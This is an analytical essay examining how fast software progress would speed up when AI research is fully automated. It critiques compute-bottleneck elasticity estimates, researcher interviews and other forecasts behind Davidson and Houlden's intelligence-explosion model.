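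Davidson and Houlden discuss a similar objection about p and r. They argue that the best evidence bears on r directly, so a high draw of p should imply that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster. This is a fair defence of sampling p and r separately, but it doesn't apply to f. A better defence of sampling f separately from p is that f also rests on other evidence, including what researchers say about extra labour, and that an exponent fitted to ordinary growth may not hold for a 900-fold jump. That would justify a loose link between f and p, but having no link is hard to justify, since any reason to think that extra labour is valuable should raise both. A forecaster could draw p first, compute 900^p, and then multiply or divide the result by a random factor of up to two or three.

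The 59 at the top of the range also requires p to be 0.6. Since λ can't sensibly exceed 1, p can reach 0.6 only if labour's weight α is at least 0.6. If λ stays at 0.6, α has to be 1, which means that experiment hardware contributes nothing to software progress. The fast end of this range is therefore unlikely if hardware matters much.

### When experiment hardware runs short

With α at 0.5, a fixed stock of hardware weakens the effect of extra labour, but the fiftieth doubling of labour still raises research input by the same proportion as the first. This is because Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to exactly 1, which they acknowledge is an important assumption. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which cost-minimising firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive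 relative to compute.

If σ is above 1, economists call the inputs gross substitutes, and labour can increasingly do without compute. If σ is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and extra labour eventually becomes useless without more compute. A more general formula covers all three cases:

$$f = \left[\alpha M^{\rho} + 1-\alpha\right]^{\lambda/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/ρ, is the factor by which research input grows when labour is multiplied by M and compute stays the same. The exponent λ then applies the parallel-work penalty. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes M^p.

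For example, suppose ρ = −0.5, so that σ is about 0.67. With M = 900, M^ρ is 1/30. Half of that is 0.017, and adding 0.5 for compute gives 0.517. Raising this to the power −2 gives 3.7, and raising that to the power 0.6 gives a starting speedup of 2.2. Adding more copies would change almost nothing, because the labour term is already close to zero. Even with unlimited labour, research input could rise by a factor of at most 0.5^(−2), or 4, which gives a speedup of 4^0.6, or 2.3.

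| ρ | σ | M = 10 | M = 900 | M = 20,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 20 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The three rows hardly differ when labour rises tenfold, but they differ by more than a factor of three at 900 times the labour. The effects of small increases in staff would therefore be weak evidence of which row is right. The disagreement over the size of the AI workforce matters much more if ρ is zero than if it is −0.5. Going from 900 to 20,000 times the labour multiplies f by 2.5 in the first case and raises it by about 3% in the second.

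Exempting thinking speed from λ raises all of these figures. With 30 copies at 30 times human speed, f is 15 at ρ = 0, 7.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.5 at ρ = −0.5. A starting speedup near 8 therefore results either from applying λ to speed and assuming no compute bottleneck, or from exempting speed and assuming a mild bottleneck.

A compute bottleneck also affects progress after the jump. As labour becomes abundant, its weight in research input falls from 0.5 to about 0.20 at M = 900 if ρ is −0.2, and to about 0.03 if ρ is −0.5. Because r equals λ times this weight divided by β, keeping β at 0.25 makes r about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. Software progress would then jump and immediately begin to slow. A forecaster who lowers f to 4 because compute is scarce but keeps r at 1.2 accounts for the bottleneck in the initial jump but not in the progress that follows.

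### Evidence from the AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for research at frontier AI companies. They reason that if a company tries to keep its research costs low, its purchases show how easily chips can replace researchers. If researchers become more expensive relative to chips and the company responds by using many more chips per researcher, the two must be easy to substitute for each other. The slope of that response is σ.

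Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They take headcounts from the business database PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and estimate wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. Nobody publishes how much computation these companies spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu take the computation used for training released models and divide it by three. That ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they apply it to every company in every year.

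They measure experiment compute in two ways. The first is raw compute, the total number of operations available for research. The second is the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest model. This equals research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment a thousand times smaller than the largest model is just as informative, the factor is 1,000. By the second measure, a company whose hardware grows tenfold gains no experiment compute if its models also grow tenfold.

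The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, was 2.58 using raw compute, which would make the two strong substitutes. Using near-frontier experiments, it was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

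Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on restricted samples and with altered data. The last column of this table puts their raw-compute estimates into the formula for f, again with M = 900, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments | f implied by raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 | 30 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 | 20 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 | 31 |
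| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 | 29 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 | 5.1 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 | 31 |

All the estimates based on near-frontier experiments imply an f of about 1, meaning that full automation would hardly speed up software progress.

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but the version with different compute prices estimates σ at 0.89, which is below 1 and would make compute and labour complements. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could easily be 1. In their theory, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the returns to research be high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

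The near-frontier estimate has a more serious problem. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also conflicts with the σ of zero that the estimate implies. If σ were zero, companies would need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so a company whose number of experiments stayed constant would have had no reason to hire. These companies hired a great many people over the decade, so either the number of experiments grew or the extra researchers were worth more than a σ of zero allows.

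The raw-compute estimate is based on better data but has its own problem. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Neither estimate deserves much weight on its own, and together they rule out very little, since any f from 1 to 30 would be consistent with one version or another.

Newer models leave open whether compute is a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements the capabilities of the AI models, citing Whitfill and Wu. It lists the compute that runs the AI researchers as a separate possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour substitutes for human labour, and leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

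That division affects f as well, because AI researchers and their experiments need the same kind of chips. Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant, but a company might use half of it to run its new AI researchers. This would reduce the starting speedup by about a fifth if ρ is zero, from 7.7 to 6.3, and by a third if ρ is −0.5, from 2.2 to 1.5.

### Replies to the compute objection

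Davidson discusses the objection in an essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which Whitfill and Wu recommend as a summary of the debate. His paper with Houlden also gives several replies to the objection.

Most importantly, better researchers need less compute to learn the same thing. Davidson and Houlden point to analyses in which abundant AI labour makes it possible to run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, and waste less computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would raise the factor for extrapolating from small experiments. They show that the factor doesn't affect their conclusions as long as it is constant, but a constant factor assumes that AI systems extrapolate no better than people. If AI researchers were ten times better at it, the company could in effect run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Even with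 ρ at −0.5, the starting speedup would then be 8.1 instead of 2.2.

This reply seems strong, but it depends on judgement improving, and thirty copies of an average researcher don't extrapolate any better than the original. They may have more time to plan each experiment, though there is presumably some limit to what planning can achieve.

Davidson and Houlden also argue that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run more of these than they used to, because training runs have grown along with the hardware. Software progress has continued anyway, so holding hardware fixed should slow progress less than it might seem. This argument works reasonably well for estimating r, which is how they use it, but it is less helpful for f. It treats near-frontier experiments as the input that counts, and Whitfill and Wu found that extra labour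 is worth almost nothing by that measure. The argument shows that progress doesn't need a growing number of large experiments, but not whether 900 times the labour would speed it up.

Another reply is that some kinds of progress need little experimentation. Davidson and Houlden think experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after pretraining, so AI researchers can move to these if research on pretraining gets stuck. But Davidson and Houlden also warn that such improvements may run into steep diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same, so they may support a high speedup only for a while.

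Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu explain why this doesn't help if the experiments have to be near the frontier. An algorithm that halves the compute for an experiment also lets the company train a model twice as large in effective terms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The company could stop scaling up its models and run more experiments instead, but it would give up some of the gain in capability.

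Together, the replies make the severe case of ρ = −0.5 hard to believe for AI research, because it implies that no number of researchers, however fast, could make software improve more than four times as fast as before. They don't establish that ρ is zero. A mild bottleneck seems more likely than none, and it would put f at about 4 if λ applies to speed and about 7 or 8 if it doesn't.

### Stretching the formula to enormous workforces

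Even with unlimited chips, there may be a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models ignore this limit. The article summarises his paper on the bounded parallelizability of research and development. The standard models include diminishing returns, through exponents like λ, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In these models, enough researchers could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast.

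His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and later improvements depend on earlier ones. The formula f = M^p has no such limit. With p at 0.3, ten billion times the labour gives an f of 1,000, so software would double about every two hours, which is less time than much of the experimental work in AI takes to run.

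Trammell proposes that effective research input equals the raw amount of research labour and compute, up to a ceiling set by what he calls parallelization technology. This is whatever lets people or AIs divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents cooperate on one project. Unlike the ceilings in the compute table, this one can rise without new hardware, because researchers can work on raising it.

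The outcome after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than technology as a whole, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. Past estimates that software improves faster than research inputs grow, which Eth and Davidson use to argue for r above 1, would therefore no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

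Trammell expects a ceiling for two reasons. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments in parallel but don't make any single one finish sooner. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Automated researchers should coordinate much more easily than people, since they can start from identical knowledge and share code and logs without any training period. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to automated researchers to raise the ceiling by a large amount all at once.

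This jump affects f, but nobody knows how large it is. If the best available methods could use 100 times the labour but no more, the simulation's formula would give an f of 100^0.3, or about 4, whether the company had 900 or 20,000 times its former research labour. If the ceiling jumped to several thousand times, f would be the same as before and the ceiling would take effect later. Trammell's objection applies more strongly to the later stages in any case. Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the effective limit is 44 doublings, by the end of which the formula has to describe a workforce about eighteen trillion times larger than the one at the start.

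Some of Trammell's other points suggest that λ could be higher or lower for AI researchers than for human ones. Copies of one model share its biases, so today a hundred of them may duplicate each other's work more than a hundred people would. He thinks that further training should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI researchers also won't leave to found competing companies, and each can improve its judgement much faster than a person can. Human research fields may also lose some quality as they grow because they take on less able people, which wouldn't happen with copies.

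Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and record how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. The limit would be the point where additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly it can rise. If every group also had the same hardware for experiments, the results would give f for each multiple of labour tested, so researchers wouldn't have to choose α, λ or ρ.

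## Checking the figure against researchers' estimates

Nobody can yet test how much faster software would improve with 900 times the research labour, so the outside evidence on f consists of judgements by people who do AI research or forecast it. Davidson and Houlden convert several of these judgements into starting speedups of 10, 28 and 21, and compare them with the 15 from their economic formula. All four figures are higher than the median of 8 that they use in the model.

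### What five researchers expected

Forethought's interviews come closest to the model's definition, because the interviewers described the same AI workforce. Each of the five researchers first chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken with that workforce. The interviewers then asked how long the whole field would take to improve AI by as much as it normally would in 3, 10 or 30 years. Finally, they asked how much each of four possible ways around a shortage of compute would help: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips.

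The table turns the answers into speedups. The last column multiplies together each researcher's figures for the four ways around the compute shortage.

| Researcher | One past project | 3 years of normal progress | 10 years of normal progress | Four sources multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 (for 5 years) | no answer | partly in words |
| 3 | 8 to 11 or more | 20 (for 60 years) | no answer | 400 to 20,000 |
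| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 4 to 25 or more |
| 5 | no answer | 3 | 5 to 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

The answers in the third column have a geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) of 5. Using the ten-year answers, where researchers gave them, hardly changes this mean. Davidson and Houlden double the 5 to get a software speedup of 10. Correcting for growing hardware subtracts 1 from each doubled answer, which gives software speedups of 2, 5.7, 39, 19 and 5, with a geometric mean of 8.4.

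Although the average is stable, the researchers disagreed about what happens after the jump. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to go ten times as fast as normal and the next seven only about twice as fast as normal. Researcher 5 expected those next seven years of progress to take a year at most. The interview answers are averages over months or years, so they combine f with the acceleration or slowdown that follows.

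Five researchers are too few to give a precise estimate. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 1.4 to 18. The sample wasn't random, because the interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks, and Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. Leaving out researcher 3 lowers the mean from 5 to 3.5. The interviews also took place before reasoning models appeared and before AI agents could do much research work.

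The researchers' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said there was already a queue of experiments waiting for compute. Small experiments depend more on coding time than on compute, so an AI workforce could run many more of them. But some techniques only work at scale. One researcher said that training on human feedback helps models the size of GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. If so, thousands of experiments on small models wouldn't have shown a company that the technique works.

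### Why the separate sources add up to more

When each researcher's estimates for separate sources of speedup are multiplied together, the products have a geometric mean of 14, which Davidson and Houlden double to 28. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a research supplement to *AI 2027*, note that these products are typically much higher than the researchers' direct answers. They find this unsurprising, since the uncertainties were huge and the researchers spent little time on the questions.

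The products for researchers 1 and 5 are about the same as their direct answers or lower. Researcher 3, however, thought that better allocation of resources alone might make a project 10 to 100 times faster, but stressed how uncertain this was. Multiplying the middle values of researcher 3's ranges gives about 2,800. If the average of 14 includes that figure, the other four products must average about 3.7, close to those researchers' direct average of 3.5. Nearly all of the gap between 5 and 14 would then come from researcher 3's widest guess.

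Researchers 2 and 4 also answered some of the questions in words. For example, Researcher 4 thought that smaller experiments would "massively" speed things up, so whoever calculated the average had to choose a number to represent that answer.

Multiplying the estimates assumes that the sources of speedup are independent, but they overlap. Some researchers counted an experiment as having a bug if it asked a misguided question, which is also a failure of design. A company can save the time lost to that experiment only once. Smaller experiments and better allocation both free up chips, and the second saving helps less once the first has eased the shortage.

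Another error goes in the other direction. Apart from the question about resources, the estimates cover only the experimental part of a project. Researcher 5's figures make experiments about 1.4 times as fast. If coding and analysis normally take half of a project and the AI copies do them in a thirtieth of the time, the whole project goes about 2.8 times as fast, close to researcher 5's direct answer of 3.

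Breaking a question into parts helps people consider gains they might otherwise forget. But given the overlap and the influence of one respondent, 28 deserves much less weight than 10.

### From a tenth of the compute to 21

Kokotajlo and Lifland take a different approach. They want to know how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up software progress. They define this as an AI that can do the job of the best human researcher, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, each working 30 times as fast. They start with today's researchers and change one thing at a time:

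| Change | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 | Poll of six researchers, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 | Their own judgement |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | about 52 | Survey of eight researchers, adjusted |
| The workforce is less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 | Guess |

The first factor can be estimated from how much a person slows down when her compute shrinks, because someone who works 30 times as fast on the same chips has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of her own thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of the compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Because these researchers use less compute than those at the leading companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to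 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth to get 22%. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they round to 7.

Davidson and Houlden stop after the second row, which gives them 21, because their definition matches average researchers, not the best ones. They describe the survey answer as progress being 40% slower, which matches the original poll, but the 21 relies on the adjusted figure of 40% as fast, or 60% slower. If the response follows a constant exponent, the original median of 60% as fast would make researchers about 14 times as productive at thirtyfold speed, and the total would be 42. The lowest answer in the poll, 20% as fast, would give a total of about 8.

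The same six people estimated how much faster they would work with ten times the compute, and their median was 1.18 times. If the exponent were constant, a tenth of the compute would leave them at 85% of their speed, not the 60% they estimated. The loss from having less compute is steeper than the gain from having more, which suggests that labour and compute are complements. A curve of the kind in the previous section can fit both answers if ρ is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of about an eighth. On that curve, making labour 30 times as fast multiplies progress by about 11, so even strong complementarity needn't imply a small f if compute currently matters less than labour. Six informal answers can't establish ρ or compute's weight, though.

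The figures of 21 and 15 come from different sources, but both multiply a gain from speed by a gain from extra copies (7 × 3 and 5.5 × 2.8). The poll in effect measures labour's weight α, at about 0.6 instead of the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden assume. The agreement is mildly reassuring about α but doesn't test whether multiplying the two gains is right.

The figure of 21 also leaves out the loss of diversity among copies of one model. Multiplying it by the middle of the range in the last row, just under 0.5, would reduce it to about 10.

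### A superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate the speedup source by source, for two kinds of AI. A superhuman coder does the coding work of research as well as the company's best programmers, but much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies, while people still choose most of the experiments and interpret the results. Four gains and one loss make up its speedup:

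| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving all the chips to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and idle chips | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The first source of speedup is labour substituting for compute. If a company gave all its chips to its best team, the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team with 20% of the chips would work only about 1.5 times as fast with all of them. If coding took almost no time, the team could work nearly five times as fast. They estimate a speedup of 5.8 from all the sources together, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and settle on 5.

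For the superhuman AI researcher, they add further gains in the same areas and two from research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Having many more researchers think about each choice might improve taste enough to multiply progress by 2 to 8, and matching the best person's taste might multiply it by another 1.5 to 5. The total multiplier is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

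Davidson and Houlden's AI should speed up progress more than a superhuman coder, because it automates all of research, including the choice of experiments, but less than a superhuman AI researcher, because it matches the average researcher instead of the best one. The superhuman coder's speedup isn't a strict lower bound, because the coder programs better than the average researcher, and Davidson and Houlden consider it similar to their AI.

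A range from 5 to 417 hardly constrains f. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think that 417 is too high, and they forecast 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. They rely mainly on the 26 from the table of steps and on a figure of 24 from the Forethought interviews. To get the 24, the interview estimate is doubled to convert it to software, then multiplied by 2.5 because every AI matches the best researcher. Using 25 as the upper end gives a much more useful range for the case at hand, 5 to 25, but this range partly reuses the interview evidence.

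In the interviews, building up a speedup from separate sources gave a figure of 14, while a more direct question gave 5. Here, the corresponding figures were 417 and about 25. The more factors an estimate includes, the more room there is for counting the same gain twice.

### The company with fewer and slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800 people, none of them better than NormalCorp's median employee, working for a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, working for fifty years.

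They think NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its own time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who believes SlowCorp would be badly hampered but automation would help little has to explain why extra labour stops mattering at roughly the amount companies have today.

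Greenblatt and Lifland support the symmetry with a story about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. A human company would look like AutomatedCorp to them. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers would hardly help, and humans have no obvious reason to think their own position is different.

They consider several possible asymmetries between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. Extra workers are worth less in a larger company, which is why they made SlowCorp's workforce only five times smaller but AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. People also lose a larger share of their time to starting up and switching tasks in a single week than over a year, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that have no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. A few excellent researchers may matter more than a high average, and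 SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp mostly improves the rest.

The most serious asymmetry concerns the balance between people and chips. Cutting a farm's water to a hundredth of the usual amount greatly reduces its wheat harvest, while a hundredfold increase adds very little. An AI company may have bought researchers and chips in roughly the right proportions, so that a large cut to either does harm and a large increase is wasted. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. A company also can't buy researchers who think fifty times as fast, so it can't have balanced their cost against that of chips.

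Their point about compute is weaker if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number may have changed little, in which case history does not include the kind of imbalance that automation would create. Companies also adapt slowly to their mix of people and chips. A real SlowCorp that had always had few people and many chips would have automated more of its work, so it would do better than a normal company that suddenly lost its staff.

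The formula from the previous section can show how much the balance matters. The table gives the speedup from 900 times the labour and the slowdown from a 900th of it, with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6 applied to all labour:

| ρ | Speedup with 900 times the labour | Slowdown with 1/900 of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 times | 7.7 times |
| −0.2 | 4.0 times | 15 times |
| −0.5 | 2.2 times | 27 times |

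The two effects are equal only if ρ is zero. If the inputs are complementary, losing labour has a larger effect than gaining it, so someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be far slower and that full automation would barely double the pace of research. The thought experiment therefore can't settle the argument about compute, although it requires a sceptic to take a view on ρ.

The estimates also don't apply directly to the model. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers, all world-class and working at 50 times human speed, so 10 to 20 should be too high for 30 copies of an average researcher at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden describe a version that matches their own definition, with 30 times fewer staff working 30 times slower, but they conclude only that the multiplier might be big.

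### Later forecasts

Since then, forecasters have published more about when full automation will arrive than about how fast progress will be on its first day. METR (2025) came closest, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on general topics. METR asked them whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines hardware with better algorithms, so such growth would mean overall progress at three times its former pace.

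The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups gave 20.5% and 18%. The condition closest to full automation was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

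If hardware keeps growing and software accounts for half of progress, software must improve five times as fast to triple the overall pace. About two-thirds of Davidson and Houlden's range for f is above 5. This is compatible with the experts' view but not with the view of the most sceptical superforecasters. The comparison is loose because the survey question is about a pace that lasts two years and includes any hardware growth. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small, some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the central concept differently.

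The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025. Its announcement forecasts dates and the time between milestones, but gives no single speedup at full automation to replace the earlier figure of 25. Such a speedup would not be comparable with 25 anyway, because a superhuman AI researcher now only has to match the productivity of a project's best people and no longer needs 30 copies or thirtyfold speed.

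The model implies a different view of what determines f. It tracks coding and research taste separately, and as coding becomes automated, further improvements to it matter less and less because experiment compute is scarce. The pace at full automation therefore depends heavily on how good the AI's research taste is by then. The AI Futures Project considers taste a much more natural measure than the number of parallel copies, which Davidson and Houlden use. On this view, thirty copies of an average researcher could be worth much less than one very good researcher.

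Speed also counts for more in the new model. At Kokotajlo's settings, making coders ten times as fast is equivalent to having roughly a hundred times as many, whereas with a λ of 0.6 it is equivalent to having 46 times as many. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on what happens after automation than on dates. He expected little evidence on that question during 2026, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than particular parameter values.

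METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't model the period after automation and treats research taste and engineering as one skill. METR notes that progress after automation could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. So neither of the newer models gives a forecaster a reason to change f by any particular amount.

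### Choosing 2 to 32

Davidson and Houlden draw f from a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32, so it has a 25% chance each of falling between 2 and 4, 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 16 and 32. The median is 8. The figures from their checks, 10, 15, 21 and 28, are at roughly the 58th, 73rd, 85th and 95th percentiles. The geometric mean of these four figures is 17, about twice the median.

Their one specific reason for going lower is that less capable AI will already have found some of the easiest improvements before full automation. Otherwise, they say only that they want to err on the conservative side. They don't calculate the size of the reduction.

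It's less conservative than it looks, because the checks themselves seem too high:

| Check | As reported | After adjustment | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, direct answers | 10 | 8.4 | Hardware keeps growing, and each answer converted separately |
| Interviews, separate sources | 28 | about 6 | Researcher 3 left out, and hardware keeps growing |
| Speed with less compute | 21 | about 10 | Less diverse workforce |
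| Economic formula | 15 | 7.7 | λ applied to speed as well as copies |

Each adjustment is open to dispute. Researcher 3 may be right, and using the compute poll without adjustment would double the third figure. But the adjusted figures run from about 6 to 10, so 8 is a reasonable central estimate before accounting for earlier progress. If the adjustments are right and earlier AI will have used up the easy gains, the median should be below 8.

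The four figures also provide less evidence than four independent checks would. Two come from the same five people and the other two from nearly the same calculation, so their agreement within a factor of three shows little about how far off they could all be. A range chosen by judgement is therefore more defensible than a formal average, which would make the estimate look more precise without adding information. Davidson and Houlden state their range openly and say there is room for reasonable disagreement. The whole explosion in their model speeds up in proportion to f, so readers can easily see the effect of a different value.

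The edges of the range, 2 and 32, are harder to defend. The interviews imply software speedups from 2 to 39, so one of the five answers lies outside the range and another is exactly at its lower bound. The near-frontier estimates by Whitfill and Wu imply an f of about 1, which the simulation never draws. A lognormal distribution with the same median and the same middle half (4 to 16) would put about 9% of its probability below 2 and 9% above 32. It would fit the evidence better, because nothing in the interviews, polls or formulas suggests a sharp cutoff at 2, where values just below are impossible and values just above are as likely as any other.

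## Allowing for speedups that come before full automation

Davidson and Houlden give only one specific reason for choosing a cautious f, which is that weaker AI will speed up research before full automation. In their example, AI that fully automates research raises software progress to 30 times its original pace, but earlier systems may already have raised it to ten times that pace. Full automation would then only triple the pace. A forecaster who multiplies the previous month's pace by 30 would count the earlier speedup twice.

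A model that measures f against the right base can still overstate r and f if it leaves out the progress made by earlier systems. Those systems will have found many of the easier improvements, so software will be closer to its effective limit and r will be lower. The remaining improvements will also be harder to find, which reduces f.

### How much earlier progress takes off f

The law of motion gives a rough estimate of this reduction. At the central value of β, a year of software progress at the recent pace, which is four doublings, halves the percentage improvement that a given effort produces. The pace has held up because companies have kept adding researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. With λ at 0.6, tripling all research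 inputs multiplies the pace by 1.9, which nearly offsets the halving.

If AI pushes software ahead of its old trend, the extra progress makes research harder without any extra human researchers or chips to compensate. With M as the multiple of labour at full automation and k as the number of software doublings by which progress is ahead of trend, the starting speedup becomes

$$f = M^{p}\times 2^{-\beta k}$$

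With 900 times the labour and p at 0.3, f is 7.7 if software is on trend. It falls to 5.4 if software is half a year ahead, 3.9 if it is a year ahead and 1.9 if it is two years ahead. Software can get a year ahead without dramatic AI, because research only has to run 1.5 times as fast for two years.

This is a larger correction than Davidson and Houlden seem to have had in mind, and it depends on β, which nobody has measured well. If r is 1.7 instead of 1.2, β is 0.18 and a year's lead reduces f by about 40% instead of half. In both cases, a median f of 8 looks more like an estimate for a world where AI contributes nothing before full automation.

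Davidson and Houlden do correct r for earlier progress. They estimate that r is 1.7 for present-day AI research and assume that it falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero after ten gains. They expect three such gains by 2030, which would bring r down to about 1.2. But pretraining research would deliver three gains in six years at its ordinary rate of one every two years, so the correction leaves out any progress that AI adds. If AI put research a year ahead of that rate, the same rule would lower r by roughly another 0.1, to 1.1.

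### The gradual boost variant

Davidson and Houlden also built a version of their model that starts from today's AI instead of full automation. AI initially makes software progress 10% faster than usual. This boost then rises in a straight line for five years to a maximum, which the program draws from the same range of 2 to 32 as before.

They attribute the rise to growing hardware. Compute doubles twelve times over the five years, a 4,096-fold increase, and then stops growing. Because compute grows exponentially and the boost rises by the same amount with each doubling, the boost rises linearly with time. The rule for doubling times gains one more factor:

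$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time}\times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}\times\frac{\text{previous boost}}{\text{current boost}}$$

Starting the simulation earlier also changes two other inputs. The median of r returns to 1.7, because the simulation now covers the period before full automation and r no longer needs correcting for progress made then. The effective limit moves three years further away. Two and a half of those years represent five years of ordinary gains in training efficiency, at half an order of magnitude a year, and the rest allows for some early acceleration.

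| | Main model | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from AI | 2 to 32 from the first day | 1.1, rising over five years to between 2 and 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | 0.57 to 5.1, median 1.7 |
| Distance to the effective limit | 6 to 16 years | 9 to 19 years |
| Chance of at least 3 years of AI progress within a year | 56% | 59% |
| Chance of at least 10 years of AI progress within a year | 17% | 32% |

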